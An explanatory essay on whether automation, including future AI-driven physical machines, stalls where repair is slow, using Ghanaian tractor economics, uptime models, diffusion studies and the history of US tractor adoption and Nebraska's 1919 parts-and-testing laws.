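# Will AI automation stall where machines cannot be maintained and repaired?

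## What would it mean for automation to stall for want of repair?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Over the past two centuries it has reached nearly every country, but very unevenly. For example, *African agricultural mechanization* (Daum and Birner, 2019) cites a 2011 assessment that African farmers worked about 80% of their land with hand tools and only about 5% with tractors. Economists have offered many reasons for gaps like this. One of the simpler ones is that machines break and bring in no income until they are fixed, and in some places nobody can repair them quickly or cheaply.

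People who work on African farming often treat it as common knowledge that machines fall out of use for want of repair. *Mechanizing Africa's farms won't work unless we do it differently* (Bechdol, 2026), by the deputy head of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, describes idle equipment, spare parts out of reach, and upkeep that costs more than the farm earns. *Towards systemic support for agricultural mechanisation in sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), a call to action from CIRAD, the French centre for agricultural research in developing countries, similarly reports that farmers quickly abandon equipment for want of training, parts or working maintenance services. Neither gives a count of the machines out of use, and both also blame machines that never suited the land. The claim is plausible and has a lot of experience behind it, but it still needs testing.

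Repair matters to AI automation because much of the work in any economy is physical. Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, would presumably have to plough, carry, build and clean as well as write and calculate. If the machines that do this work need maintenance and repair as tractors do, better software alone may not be enough for them to be used everywhere.

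### What keeps a tractor running

*The neglected governance challenges of agricultural mechanisation in Africa* (Daum and Birner, 2017) gives the fullest account of the life of a second-hand tractor in northern Ghana. It draws on interviews with 104 people, from drivers and mechanics to bankers and ministry staff, and on eight group sessions in villages. The tractor maker Deere & Company paid for the fieldwork, which matters because the paper argues for helping private dealers over state imports. The tractor costs about $10,000 and comes from Europe, often in such poor condition that dealers build one working machine out of two. Its owner, who may be a larger farmer, a teacher or a shopkeeper, runs a hire service, working other people's land for a fee, usually through a hired driver.

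Maintenance starts with routine servicing, such as changing the oil, keeping filters clean, greasing parts, and checking belts and bolts, but much of this never happens. Parts dealers told Daum and Birner that owners rarely buy filters and that dust often gets into engines during oil changes. Owners pay drivers by the acre, so drivers lose money when they stop to service a machine, while owners pay for breakdowns. In one survey of 61 drivers in the town of Ejura, 97% did not follow the recommended maintenance rules.

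Manufacturers expect wearing parts, such as filters, seals and plough discs, to fail, and owners are supposed to replace them in time. Bad fuel shortens the parts' lives. Sellers thin diesel with kerosene, which buyers cannot easily detect, and mechanics see many broken fuel and hydraulic pumps as a result. When Ghana's currency lost most of its value between 2008 and 2014, imported parts became more expensive, so owners bought fewer of them and switched to cheap copies. Doing so saves money in the current season but makes a breakdown in the next one more likely.

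When a tractor breaks down in Ghana, a roadside mechanic usually diagnoses the fault. These mechanics typically learned the trade over two or three years in another mechanic's workshop, and their teachers mostly had no formal training either. Daum and Birner call some of the repairs surprisingly innovative, given the shortage of parts, but most are done by trial and error and do not last. A wrong guess can waste a part and a trip to town.

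To repair a tractor, a mechanic has to reach it with his tools and the right part, and it may be in a distant field. Even a simple breakdown takes days to fix, and occasionally weeks. Everyone ploughs when the rains come, so breakdowns cluster at the start of the ploughing season, when the few mechanics are busiest. The season lasts only 45 days in the north of Ghana and 60 in the south, according to Houssou, Diao and colleagues (2012) in *Is Specialization in Agricultural Mechanization a Viable Business Model?*.

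Every step of repair depends on money and transport. In the 2017 study, upkeep of a typical machine cost about $800 a year, on top of the $11,600 spent on the tractor, plough and maize sheller. Daum and Birner point out in their later review that banks often leave out upkeep when they lend for a tractor, and they suspect this helps explain why African tractors have short working lives. Importers who need parts urgently sometimes pay a tax they do not owe, because claiming the exemption takes too long or requires a bribe. Bad roads to the farms are among the main causes of breakdowns.

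A place's *maintenance ecosystem* is the mechanics, spare parts, tools, diagnostic knowledge, transport and finance that keep machines working there. It is *thick* where repairs are quick and cheap, and *thin* where they are slow, costly or unavailable. The same place can have a thick ecosystem for one machine and a thin one for another. In Ghana, parts for Massey Ferguson tractors are easy to find because Ghanaians have driven these tractors for decades, but the owner of a rarer make may find none.

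### Putting a number on it

Breakdowns are common even for machines in regular use. Among 123 tractor owners and drivers in the northern city of Tamale, 26% reported one breakdown in the farming season, 27% reported two, and 14% reported more than ten. The harm from these breakdowns depends on how long each one lasts.

*Repair time* is the time from a breakdown until the machine works again, including the waiting for people and parts. *Uptime* is the share of the time its owner needs a machine in which the machine works. With T for the average running time between breakdowns and R for the average repair time,

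uptime = T / (T + R).

Suppose a tractor runs for 40 days between breakdowns. If each repair takes 2 days, its uptime is 40/42, or 95%. If each repair takes 20 days, the same tractor with the same driver has an uptime of 40/60, or 67%. Uptime in this formula depends only on the ratio of repair time R to running time T. As a rough guide, to make up for a thin ecosystem where repairs take 20 days, engineers would have to make the tractor ten times as reliable, so that it ran 400 days between breakdowns and got back to 95% uptime.

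*Availability* (Adams, 2016), a short guide for NASA, distinguishes inherent availability, which counts only repair time under ideal support, from operational availability, which also counts scheduled servicing and delays for logistics and administration. If the hands-on repair takes two days in both of the cases above and the other 18 are spent waiting, both tractors have an inherent availability of 95%. Adams notes that designers can calculate the inherent figure more easily because the operational one depends on resources outside the design organisation. A brochure that quotes the inherent figure may therefore mislead a buyer where repair support is thin.

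Averages also understate how much work a seasonal machine can lose to repairs. If a tractor breaks down in January, when there is nothing to plough, a 20-day repair loses the owner no work. If the same repair begins in the first week of a 45-day season, the owner loses 44% of the season and the fees for those days, but still has to recover the price of the tractor.

### Arriving is one thing, catching on another

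Economists call the spread of a technology its *diffusion*. The word covers both how soon a place first uses the technology and how widely people there then use it. A country can start using tractors early but not widely, as when its only tractor is on a ministry farm.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured adoption lag and intensity of use separately for 25 major technologies, including telephones, steamships, tractors and personal computers, in 139 countries. When the use of a technology, relative to the size of the economy, is plotted against time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape. Late adoption shifts a country's curve to the right, and sparing use shifts it down. Comin and Mestieri fitted a common curve and estimated both shifts for each country and technology, allowing for the effect of income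 on demand.

The average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed for adoption lags but widened for intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain the gap in use. Their measure of intensity reflects every obstacle specific to one technology in one country, and their examples include roads for cars and access to credit. Slow repair would also affect the measure, but the measure would not separate it from other obstacles.

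AI will probably spread in two ways. *Remote AI* runs in distant data centres, and people reach it by phone or computer. When a server fails, a technician at the data centre replaces it, and a user in Tamale may never notice. *Physical automation* means machines that do physical work on site, such as robots, drones, driverless vehicles and automated tractors. A driverless tractor has the filters and pumps of an ordinary one, plus cameras, sensors and control electronics. The argument about repair applies mainly to physical automation, though phones need repair too, and the two categories can be hard to separate.

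### Three claims that are easy to run together

Somebody who says that automation will founder on repair could mean any of three things.

The mildest form of stalling is *delay*. Automation comes later to places with few mechanics and parts dealers, because these take years to appear, and then it catches up. A forecaster who believes this should push some dates back. Adoption lags have been shrinking, which is some evidence against delay as the main form of stalling, at least for the date of first use.

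The middle version is a *lasting gap*, in which the machines arrive, perhaps promptly, but people use fewer of them than elsewhere for generations. This fits the long historical record best. It would also be the easiest to overlook with AI, because journalists report the first robots in a capital city but not the lack of robots in the countryside.

In the strongest sense, automation stalls when it stops spreading although the technology works and would pay elsewhere. The historical evidence for this is thinner. The closest example in the tractor figures is Africa, which had two tractors per 1,000 hectares of arable land in 1980 and 1.3 in 2003, according to earlier work cited by Daum and Birner. This decline goes further than a stall, but they call the data patchy and often outdated, and the ratio would also fall if farmers cleared new land faster than they bought tractors. Governments had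 also imported many of the earlier machines, so part of the decline may reflect the end of subsidies.

It is also not obvious what a recovery looks like. In one Ghanaian survey from the early 2010s, 80% of tractor owners had bought their machines within the previous five years. Daum and Birner read this as a sign of rapid mechanization, and they may well be right. But the figure would be the same if tractors wore out early and owners kept replacing them.

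### What else could explain it

Slow adoption has at least five other explanations, and each has good evidence behind it.

Low wages are the most general reason, apart from a lack of repair, that automation might stall, because a machine saves less money where labour is cheap. de Souza (2026), in *Automation*, cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which ageing populations account for 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. As middle-aged workers become scarce, their wages rise and firms buy robots in their place. He also cites a study of Germany's Hartz reforms, which cut unemployment insurance and increased the supply of low-wage labour. Firms more exposed to Germany then innovated less in automation. The study concerns the invention of machines rather than their purchase, but Germany hardly lacked mechanics, so it shows that low wages alone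 can hold back automation.

The effects of small markets are harder to separate from those of poor repair. Houssou and colleagues calculated that a tractor in northern Ghana can plough at most 450 acres in the 45 days available, while a used one must plough more than 600 to earn more than the same money would in a bank. On those figures, a business there that only ploughs would lose money even if its tractor never broke down. The northern firms in their survey averaged 168 acres. Houssou and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to this low acreage, with breakdowns and slow repairs contributing. But slow repair can also cause low acreage, since a tractor that waits three weeks for a pump ploughs less.

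Repair also depends on sales, because dealers pay for their workshops and stocks of parts with money from selling tractors. Zambia's dealers together sell around 500 tractors a year, across various brands, compared with 30,000 in Germany. A small market may therefore keep machines out by leaving dealers too little money for repair, in which case training mechanics would help less than one might hope.

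Scarce credit keeps people from buying machines at all. Ghanaian banks charged up to 35% a year and required repayment within 12 months, or 24 at most. Unreliable power affects electric machines, and tractors are similarly vulnerable to diesel shortages. In July 2014 Ghana had fallen behind on its debts to foreign suppliers, who released no fuel for several weeks. Bad policy includes slow customs and governments giving tractors to political friends. It can also directly create thin repair. Ghana's government bought tractors with cheap foreign loans that required it to choose makes from the lending country, so it ended up with many brands and too few tractors of each for anyone to stock the parts.

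Of the 68 people in the 2017 study who dealt with tractors directly, 40% brought up poor access to mechanics without prompting, and 37% brought up credit. These answers do not settle the matter, because they came mostly from people already in the tractor business. A farmer who never wanted a tractor because labourers were cheap would not complain about mechanics.

Machines that people already own provide better evidence. Low wages and expensive credit could explain why people buy few tractors, but not, by themselves, why many sit broken when people nearby would pay to use them. Comparisons within one country are more useful still, because wages, interest rates and fuel supply are roughly the same. One such comparison arose by accident in Ghana. Private buyers chose almost exclusively Massey Ferguson and Ford tractors, whose parts are easy to get, while the state imported Farmtracs, among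 others, for subsidised hire centres. Daum and Birner interviewed nine of the people running these centres and found that only five of the 14 Farmtracs they had between them worked.

Lack of repair may not fully explain this result, because some recipients regarded the state's tractors as a gift, and people look after gifts less carefully than things they saved up for. Ruling that out would require comparing two brands that the same owner bought with his own money, or studying a district where a parts dealer opened while wages and credit stayed the same. If use then rises, repair was holding it back, but if the tractors run better and nobody buys more of them, the obstacle was something else.

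## How does slow repair make a useful machine unprofitable?

Interest, insurance and loss of value cost a tractor's owner about the same whether the tractor ploughs 180 hectares in a season or 60. The owner can recover these costs only from the land it ploughs, so each ploughing day lost while waiting for a part raises the cost of every hectare it does plough.

Whether a Ghanaian tractor owner makes money depends largely on how many hectares the tractor ploughs. *Big tractors, but small farms* (Houssou, Asante-Addo and colleagues, 2015) uses a 2013 survey of eight districts to calculate profits for 214 owners who hired out their tractors for ploughing only. The profitable owners ploughed 184 hectares on average and the loss-making ones 63. Owners in both groups had paid about 17,150 cedis for a tractor and plough, and their interest and depreciation came to about 2,900 cedis a year. That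 was 16 cedis per hectare for the profitable owners and 47 for the others, out of a fee of 80 to 100 cedis.

The loss-making owners also spent slightly more on maintenance in total, and about three times as much per hectare because they ploughed much less land. More frequent breakdowns could explain this, but the survey does not establish why they ploughed so little. Houssou and colleagues list breakdowns and slow repairs as one limit on hiring out tractors, along with travel between farms, tractor size and the length of the season.

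Even the loss-making owners took in more than they spent on fuel, labour and upkeep, so they had reason to keep their tractors running, but they did not earn enough to replace them. If slow repair pushes owners into this position, the number of tractors will fall only years later, as they wear out.

### One owner's accounts

Daum and Birner set out the accounts of a typical tractor owner in Wa East, a district in Ghana's Upper West region. He pays $11,589 for a second-hand tractor, its registration, a plough and a sheller, which strips maize from the cob. He ploughs 150 hectares a year at $41 each and keeps one bag in ten of the maize he shells, which gives him 200 bags to sell. They then assume that better access to parts and trained technicians would let him plough 190 hectares.

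| US dollars a year | 150 hectares | 190 hectares (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughing fees, less 2% unpaid | 6,027 | 7,634 |
| Maize from shelling | 1,666 | 1,666 |
| Maintenance | −807 | −807 |
| Fuel | −2,411 | −3,032 |
| Labour | −713 | −873 |
| Insurance, renewals and other costs | −327 | −358 |
| Left over each year | 3,435 | 4,230 |
| Internal rate of return | 27% | 35% |

The internal rate of return is the interest rate at which the money left over each year, here for ten years, would exactly repay the purchase price. If the owner can raise money at a lower rate, the tractor is worth buying. The published table lists a 2% rate of unpaid fees but does not deduct it from the $6,150 ploughing revenue for the 150-hectare case. The 27% return can be reproduced only by deducting those fees.

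Each extra hectare brings in about $20 after fuel, the driver and unpaid fees, so 40 more hectares add about $800 a year. But the 40 hectares are an assumption. The owner said he had enough unmet demand, and other people Daum and Birner interviewed found the figure reasonable, as did owners closer to towns, who have better access to mechanics. Nobody observed an owner before and after his repairs became faster. Daum and Birner also hold maintenance at $807 in both cases, although a tractor that ploughs a quarter more land presumably wears faster.

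The assumed gain may also be slightly too large for one season, since the northern limit of 450 acres per tractor is about 180 hectares. At 180 hectares the return would be about 33%. Some owners told Daum and Birner that they plough up to 320 hectares, so the limit may be too low, or these owners may follow the rains between regions.

A return of 27% is still good, so on these figures slow repair reduces profit without eliminating it. Daum and Birner conclude that hire services are profitable unless serious breakdowns occur. But much of the safety margin comes from shelling maize, and without it the return falls to 11%. At their 7% discount rate, Daum and Birner's figures imply that an owner who only ploughs needs about 130 hectares a year to break even, while one who also shells needs about 60. An overhaul costs more than $3,000, nearly a whole year's surplus even for the owner with a sheller.

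The more a machine costs, the fewer days its owner can afford to lose to breakdowns. In *Meeting Ghanaian Farmers' Demand for a Full Range of Mechanization Services*, Houssou, Aboagye and Kolavalli (2016) calculated the break-even point for a new Brazilian tractor that cost 158,000 cedis with its plough, or nearly $40,000. In the Northern region, its owner would have to plough 394 hectares a year to break even, about twice what one tractor can manage in the season. If he also shelled 4,900 bags of maize after the harvest, he would need to plough only 178 hectares. That would still take about 44 of the season's 45 ploughing days, so he could lose only about one day to breakdowns. Owners who offered shelling in a 2013 survey averaged about 1,500 bags.

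### When the tractors break down together

The season is short partly because farmers grow maize. Cossar and Gollin (2018) explain that the crop is highly profitable in northern Ghana but only marginally suited to the climate, so farmers have strong reasons to prepare their land within a few days of the first rains. Tractors that have been in storage for months all start work in the same week, which leads to a large share of the season's breakdowns.

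Suppose a district's only mechanic needs two days for each repair. If five tractors break down at least two days apart, each is back at work after two days. If all five break down on the same morning, the last one is out of service for ten days, and the average rises from two days to six. More mechanics would prevent the queue, but they would have little to do for much of the year, which is one reason rural districts have so few.

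These delays are common. Daum and Birner cite a study of 136 Ghanaian tractor businesses in which 86% could not use their tractors for the whole cultivation period because of breakdowns.

The farmer waiting for the tractor may lose more than its owner does. Daum and Birner cite trials in which planting maize 14 days late cut the yield by up to 30%. At the yield and price they assume, a hectare of maize brings in $300, so the delay could cost the farmer $90. The owner loses about $20 on a hectare he fails to plough, and may lose nothing if he has enough other customers. Owners therefore have less reason than farmers to pay for quick repair, unless farmers can pay extra for reliable service. Owners also prefer to serve large fields first, so small farmers tend to bear most of the delay.

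### Why lenders and buyers stay away

The owner in Wa East has a surplus of $3,435 a year, so he needs about three years and five months to recover what he paid. With better repair he would need about two years and nine months. Ghanaian banks, as the previous section noted, wanted loans repaid within two years. If he borrowed the whole price for two years at 35%, he would owe about $9,000 a year, more than twice his surplus with or without better repair. Inflation would raise his fees somewhat, but not enough to cover the payments. To afford to borrow the whole price, he would need a longer loan as well as quicker repair.

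Slow repair probably affects lending by raising the risk of default. Banks want regular repayments, but a tractor earns most of its money in a few weeks, so one long breakdown can leave the owner without income for most of a year while instalments are due. In Ghana's state scheme for subsidised tractors, buyers had repaid only 35% of what they owed. Daum and Birner attribute this partly to breakdowns, although officials suspected that some buyers could have paid and chose not to. Bankers, however, complained mostly about a lack of land titles and other collateral. When Denmark's aid agency agreed to cover half the default risk on some tractor loans, the three banks involved lowered their interest rates.

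Most buyers therefore use their savings or borrow from relatives. A buyer putting his savings into a single tractor will be wary of a make that nobody nearby can repair. Buyers also find it hard to judge the condition of a used tractor, so they choose mainly by brand and price. Daum and Birner warn that this can lock a market into brands whose parts are easy to get, even if the tractors are of only modest quality.

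### Many tractors with good repair, or few with bad

If buyers choose machines that people nearby can repair, and mechanics and parts dealers settle where there are enough machines, each side waits for the other to come first. A small model shows the possible results.

Let N be the number of tractors of one make in a district. A parts dealer needs a yearly income F to pay for stock, premises and his own living, and he earns m a year on each tractor. He opens a shop only if

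N × m ≥ F, that is, if N is at least F/m.

If F is $10,000 and m is $200, about a quarter of the upkeep on the tractor in Wa East, the dealer needs 50 tractors. Suppose each repair to the tractor in the previous section's uptime example takes 2 days with a dealer nearby and 20 days without one. Its uptime is then 95% with the dealer and 67% without. The results below are for an owner who only ploughs, with costs and fees from Daum and Birner's accounts.

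| Tractors of the make in the district | Repair time | Hectares ploughed by each | Yearly profit per tractor, after the cost of buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 20 days | 120 | −$170 |
| 50 or more | 2 days | 171 | +$850 |

Two districts with the same land, wages and weather can end up with different numbers of tractors. If a district starts with 30, owners lose money and do not replace their machines when they wear out, so no dealer ever comes. The few tractors that remain belong to owners with a large farm or plenty of maize to shell. If a district starts with 60, owners make money and their neighbours buy tractors too, until no more land needs ploughing. Either situation can last indefinitely, but a temporary shock, such as a few years without affordable parts, could move a district from many tractors to few.

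The model has this trap only when a tractor loses money with slow repair and makes money with quick repair. On the Ghanaian figures, an owner who only ploughs is in this position, because he loses money if repairs take more than about 15 days. An owner who also shells maize at the rate in Daum and Birner's accounts makes money even with 20-day repairs. If enough people in a district could do the same, they would buy tractors despite slow repair, the number of tractors would pass 50, and a dealer would come. But in the 2013 survey, only about a fifth of owners who hired out their tractors named shelling as a main service. Where fees are so low that a tractor loses money even with 2-day repairs, a dealer would not make it profitable.

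Adding machines shortens repairs only up to a point. Crampes and Renault (2015), in *The Repairman Problem Revisited*, prove that when many small production units fail independently, the number of repairers has to grow roughly in proportion. Once a district's first workshop is full, further tractors need further mechanics, and repairs get no quicker. The gain comes mainly from having enough tractors to support that first workshop, and reaching that size matters especially for parts. If one tractor in ten needs a new pump each year, a spare pump will sit on a dealer's shelf for about a year in a district with ten tractors, and for about a month in a district with a hundred.

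A common brand helps because each dealer serves the owners of one make. If a district has 150 tractors spread evenly over five brands, no brand reaches the 50 a dealer needs, but if all 150 are of one brand, the district has three times that number. Ghana's state imports were spread over too many brands, and in 2012 parts dealers recommended that the government import only a few. Importing parts seems to require far more than 50 tractors. Daum and Birner report that Ghana had 1,306 Farmtrac tractors and that even this was too few to make private investment in their parts worthwhile, partly because many were already out of use. But where one brand is common, a better tractor from a new maker will have trouble getting started.

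Hire services help by letting people with modest farms own tractors. In the 2013 survey, owners who hired out their machines ploughed about 185 hectares a year, compared with 21 for owners who did not. Houssou and colleagues put the break-even point at about 90 hectares, and the average owner's own farm provides 20 of them. Without hire, a tractor would pay only on farms several times that size, and few districts would have enough such farms to support a dealer. A hire company with 50 tractors of one make could also be large enough on its own to stock parts and employ a mechanic.

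However, hiring out machines does not by itself speed up repairs. *Why Africa Doesn't Need More Tractor Owners*, an article by Hello Tractor, which earns its money from tractor hire, concedes that a tractor nobody can repair quickly stands idle whoever owns it.

### Does one failed step spoil the whole product?

Some economists make a stronger claim about steps like repair, which is that doing one of them badly can ruin the value of everything else. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named the idea after the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because of a failure in one kind of component, its O-rings. He imagines a product that takes n tasks. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a worker has done that task. Expected output is then

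k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B,

where k is capital, α sets how much extra capital adds, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everybody works perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, small shortfalls compound quickly. A product keeps about 60% of its value if each of ten tasks is done at a quality of 0.95, but only about 20% at 0.85. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%.

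Slow repair also gives workers less reason to train, because in the same example the reward for better work in all the other tasks falls by 75% too. A tractor driver gains little from ploughing well if his tractor is usually broken. Kremer shows that when employers cannot observe skill perfectly, an economy can settle at either a high or a low level of skill, since each worker's training pays more if others train too. The two kinds of district above are similar, although the cause there is the number of machines rather than the skill of the workers.

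Kremer's formula assumes that quantity cannot replace quality. His examples are chefs and quarterbacks, where two mediocre ones do not add up to a good one. But if slow repair keeps a third of a region's tractors out of work, the region can buy more to make up for it. On the uptime figures above, 143 tractors with 20-day repairs do the work of 100 with 2-day repairs.

*A Microeconomic Production Function* (Levhari and Sheshinski, 1970) models machines that break down at random and the workers who repair them. It fits the resulting link between machines, repairers and output to a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input partly makes up for less of another. Extra machines can therefore partly make up for slow repair, which acts more like a higher price for machines than like a failed O-ring. That price is steep for a poor region, where credit is scarce and each spare tractor and plough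 costs about $11,000.

Stocks of parts and crops can also limit the losses from slow repair. An owner can keep spare filters and seals, and Ghanaian owners strip broken tractors for parts to keep others of the same make running. Farmers can store maize until a sheller is available, so a breakdown after the harvest may delay income without destroying it.

Ploughing has fewer substitutes, since ploughed land cannot be stored up before the rains. Cossar and Gollin find that traditional methods of hand labour, such as shared labour, cannot prepare the land fast enough. Land preparation in the north is therefore closer to what growth economists call a weak link, a step that other steps cannot easily replace. But most of the losses are partial. In trials that Daum and Birner cite, a field that the tractor reaches two weeks late loses at most 30% of its maize. Kremer's extreme case applies to smallholders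 at the end of the queue, some of whom get their land ploughed too late to sow at all.

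## Who kept the first American and German tractors running?

American farmers took about fifty years to replace the horse with the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, traced the change through census and agriculture department records. The country's farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959–60 |
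|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor, whole country | 3.6% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Farms with a tractor, northern plains and western corn belt | 8.4% | 26.5% | 44.7% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| Farms with a tractor, Kentucky to Mississippi | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 18.8% | 47.2% |
| Tractors' share of farm pulling power, whole country | 11% | 40% | 65% | 88% | 97% |

Tractors came late to Mississippi. Adoption there might well have looked stalled in 1940, but by 1969, 71% of farms in the region had a tractor.

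Farmers also turned away from horses faster than the number of remaining animals suggests. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the pulling power farmers added in most years. Breeders cut back, and the average age of the country's horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. The number of horses fell slowly in large part because old ones were living out their lives.

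### Machines that wore out in a few years

The first petrol tractors were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and drive a thresher by belt but could not weed a growing crop. They also broke down often. Roy Bainer, who bought tractors early and later became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that before air filters improved, his machines lost power and needed a valve job within a year. Dust in the engine was as much a problem for him as it is for owners in Ghana.

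Makers gradually built more durable machines. Filters improved, and rubber tyres, which arrived on new models in 1932, cut the vibration that shook steel-wheeled tractors apart. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had rubber tyres. Olmstead and Rhode assume, from their reading of government farm studies, that a tractor lost 15.8% of its value each year in 1910 and 5.6% in 1960. A tractor would lose half its value in about four years at the 1910 rate and about twelve at the 1960 rate. Some of the early loss came from better models arriving, so the early rate overstates how fast the machines physically wore out.

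Between 1944 and 1960, the time American farmers spent caring for horses fell from 792 million hours a year to 109 million, while the time spent repairing and maintaining tractors and related equipment rose by about 100 million, roughly a seventh of the time saved. But a farmer could grow his own feed and breed his own horses, whereas a tractor needs parts from a factory. In 1955 farmers spent $0.4 billion on tractor repairs and maintenance, more than half of the $0.7 billion they spent, net, on new tractors.

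### Two explanations that barely mention repair

Economic historians have long argued about why farmers were slow to switch to tractors. Large farms bought tractors sooner, but farmers who bought tractors also took on more land, so Olmstead and Rhode estimated both effects together, using figures for the 48 states in eight census years between 1920 and 1959. In a state with 10% more cropland per farm, the ratio of farms with a tractor to farms without one was about 8% higher.

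Growth in farm size explains about 8% of the rise in the log odds over the period. The falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22%, although the estimates for both costs are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The remaining 70% or so is change over time that the variables do not capture. Olmstead and Rhode attribute much of this to better tractors and the spread of information. Any effect of growing numbers of mechanics and parts depots would also be part of this 70%, and the data cannot separate it from the effect of better engineering.

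They also stress that horses became cheaper as tractors spread, which made it harder for tractors to compete. In real terms, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. Feed got cheaper as well. These lower prices hurt the tractor most in the South. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped horses they had taken in trade to southern buyers.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. In their model, a farm can rent any tractor, horse or worker at the going price, has no trouble borrowing or learning, and chooses the most profitable mix each year. Given the actual prices, wages, interest rates and running costs from 1910 to 1960, the model closely matches the number of tractors, including the slow start and the later surge.

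Better tractors and higher wages drive this result. By their estimate, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930 and had halved by 1934, but they doubled in the 1940s, which favoured tractors because horse teams take more labour. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and with quality held at its 1910 level, it falls much further short. Fixing the price of horses at its 1910 level barely changes the prediction, because the animal itself is a small part of the cost of horse work. This only partly conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode, who also count cheaper feed and write mainly about the South.

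The model's fit is a weaker test than it looks, because only the ratio of the tractor stock to farm output between 1910 and 1960 is a real prediction. Manuelli and Seshadri choose some parameters to match that ratio in those two years, and they adjust farm productivity to reproduce output in every year.

Their model counts repair as a running cost, like fuel, so if a tractor sits idle for three weeks waiting for a bearing, the model includes the price of the bearing but not the lost time. If slow repair had kept many farmers from buying, the model should predict clearly more tractors than there were. It doesn't, so repair was probably not a large separate barrier in the United States as a whole. Repair may still be part of the explanation, because the "quality" buyers paid for presumably included fewer breakdowns. The model's good fit is also poor evidence about countries where repair isn't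 improving, because it was improving in the United States.

### Who built the support

The United States and Germany both developed training, testing and service for tractors, but different groups provided them. *How to create conducive institutions to enable agricultural mechanization* (Daum, Huffman and Birner, 2018) finds that private companies, above all the machinery makers, played the larger role in the United States. Germany had more coordinated government support and more help from farmers' own organisations. Their companion brief, *How to develop Knowledge and Skills for Mechanization in Africa* (2018), notes that both countries once had the kind of problems operating and maintaining machines that Ghana has today.

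They conclude that it matters little who does these jobs, but that mechanization is unlikely to happen if nobody does them. The first claim is well supported, since two quite different arrangements worked. The second is harder to establish from two countries that both succeeded. A country with good support but few tractors, or many tractors but no support, would be a better test.

In the United States, every successful tractor maker except Ford began in farm equipment. Olmstead and Rhode infer that it was easier for these firms to learn to build engines than for car makers to learn to serve farmers. The equipment firms already had sales networks, which also carried farmers' complaints and ideas back to the factory.

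Buyers of other makes took a bigger risk. The number of American tractor makers rose from six in 1905 to 186 in 1921. Farm prices then collapsed, Ford cut the price of his Fordson tractor from $625 to $395, and about two-thirds of the makers had left the business by 1924. Their customers presumably had to find parts wherever they could. By 1929 the eight big equipment firms made 96% of wheeled tractor sales, and International Harvester alone made 60%.

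This concentration probably made repair easier, although none of these economists set out to test that. American farms had about a million tractors in 1929, or a little over 300 per county. Even if International Harvester's share of the tractors already on farms was only half its share of sales, an average county had about 100 of its tractors. The parts dealer in the previous section's example needed 50. That figure is based on Ghanaian prices, and an American dealer would have needed a bigger income, but he also had ploughs and harvesters to sell.

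### Nebraska makes the sellers keep parts

In 1916 Wilmot Crozier, a Nebraska farmer, bought a "Ford" tractor. The Minneapolis company behind it had no connection to Henry Ford and had hired a man named Ford so it could use his name. According to the Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory's own history (2020), the machine was unreliable and Crozier struggled to get parts and maintenance, which nobody offered in Nebraska. Gas Engine Magazine's *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927* (1970) adds that the replacement was just as bad. His fourth tractor, a new Rumely, was the first that worked well for him.

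Crozier won a seat in the state legislature and drafted a law that took effect in July 1919. People remember it for requiring university engineers to test each tractor model and compare the results with the maker's claims before it could be sold in Nebraska. The bill's title also included the words "to compel the maintenance of adequate service stations", and the law required sellers to keep parts in the state. According to the laboratory's history, they had to have at least one parts warehouse and one repair facility in Nebraska. Farm Collector's *Nebraska tractor tests held manufacturers to their claims* describes the requirement as a full supply of parts for each model within reasonable shipping distance of customers.

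Nebraska's legislators went further in the same session. A separate act, listed in Helvey's *A Brief Digest of All Measures Passed by the Senate and House* (1919), required everyone who sold cars or tractors to stock parts somewhere in the state. A few weeks earlier, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Machinery and Engine Repairs to Be Kept Within the State* (1919) had required makers of tractors, engines, threshers and cars to open a depot with a complete supply of parts before selling anything in the state, or pay a fine of $25 to $200 for each offence.

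A single warehouse in a state nearly 700 km long could still be days from a farm by rail. The laws covered the worst case, where the part was in another state or did not exist. Others had to provide mechanics and transport to the farm.

The tests helped in a different way, by weeding out bad machines before anyone had to repair them. In *The Nebraska tractor law and rules for official tractor tests*, Chase, Brackett and colleagues (1919) promised reliable figures on power and fuel but only "some information on endurance". By late October 1920 the laboratory had completed 65 tests. Makers had withdrawn another 35 applications before sending a tractor, and three more after preliminary runs. The laboratory credits the law with driving out disreputable makers. The withdrawals support this because they came before the crash of 1921, but the crash and Ford's price cut would have closed many of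 the same firms anyway.

We cannot tell from the two states whether such laws sped up the spread of tractors. Their region already led the country in tractor adoption in 1920, within months of the laws, so the early buyers had bought their tractors without them. Decades later the issue was less contentious. When the Nebraska Legislature (1986) added a requirement to file details of where owners could get parts and service, a senator assured the chamber that manufacturers had no problem with it.

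Private companies may have led in the United States, but they had public help with training as well as testing. Carlton Zink, one of the Nebraska laboratory's chief engineers, spent the first two years of the war teaching farmers to keep their equipment running. Tractors then also had no software locks, which restrict repairs on some modern ones, so a farmer with the part and the tools could attempt the repair himself.

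### The German machinery ring, and two attempts to export it

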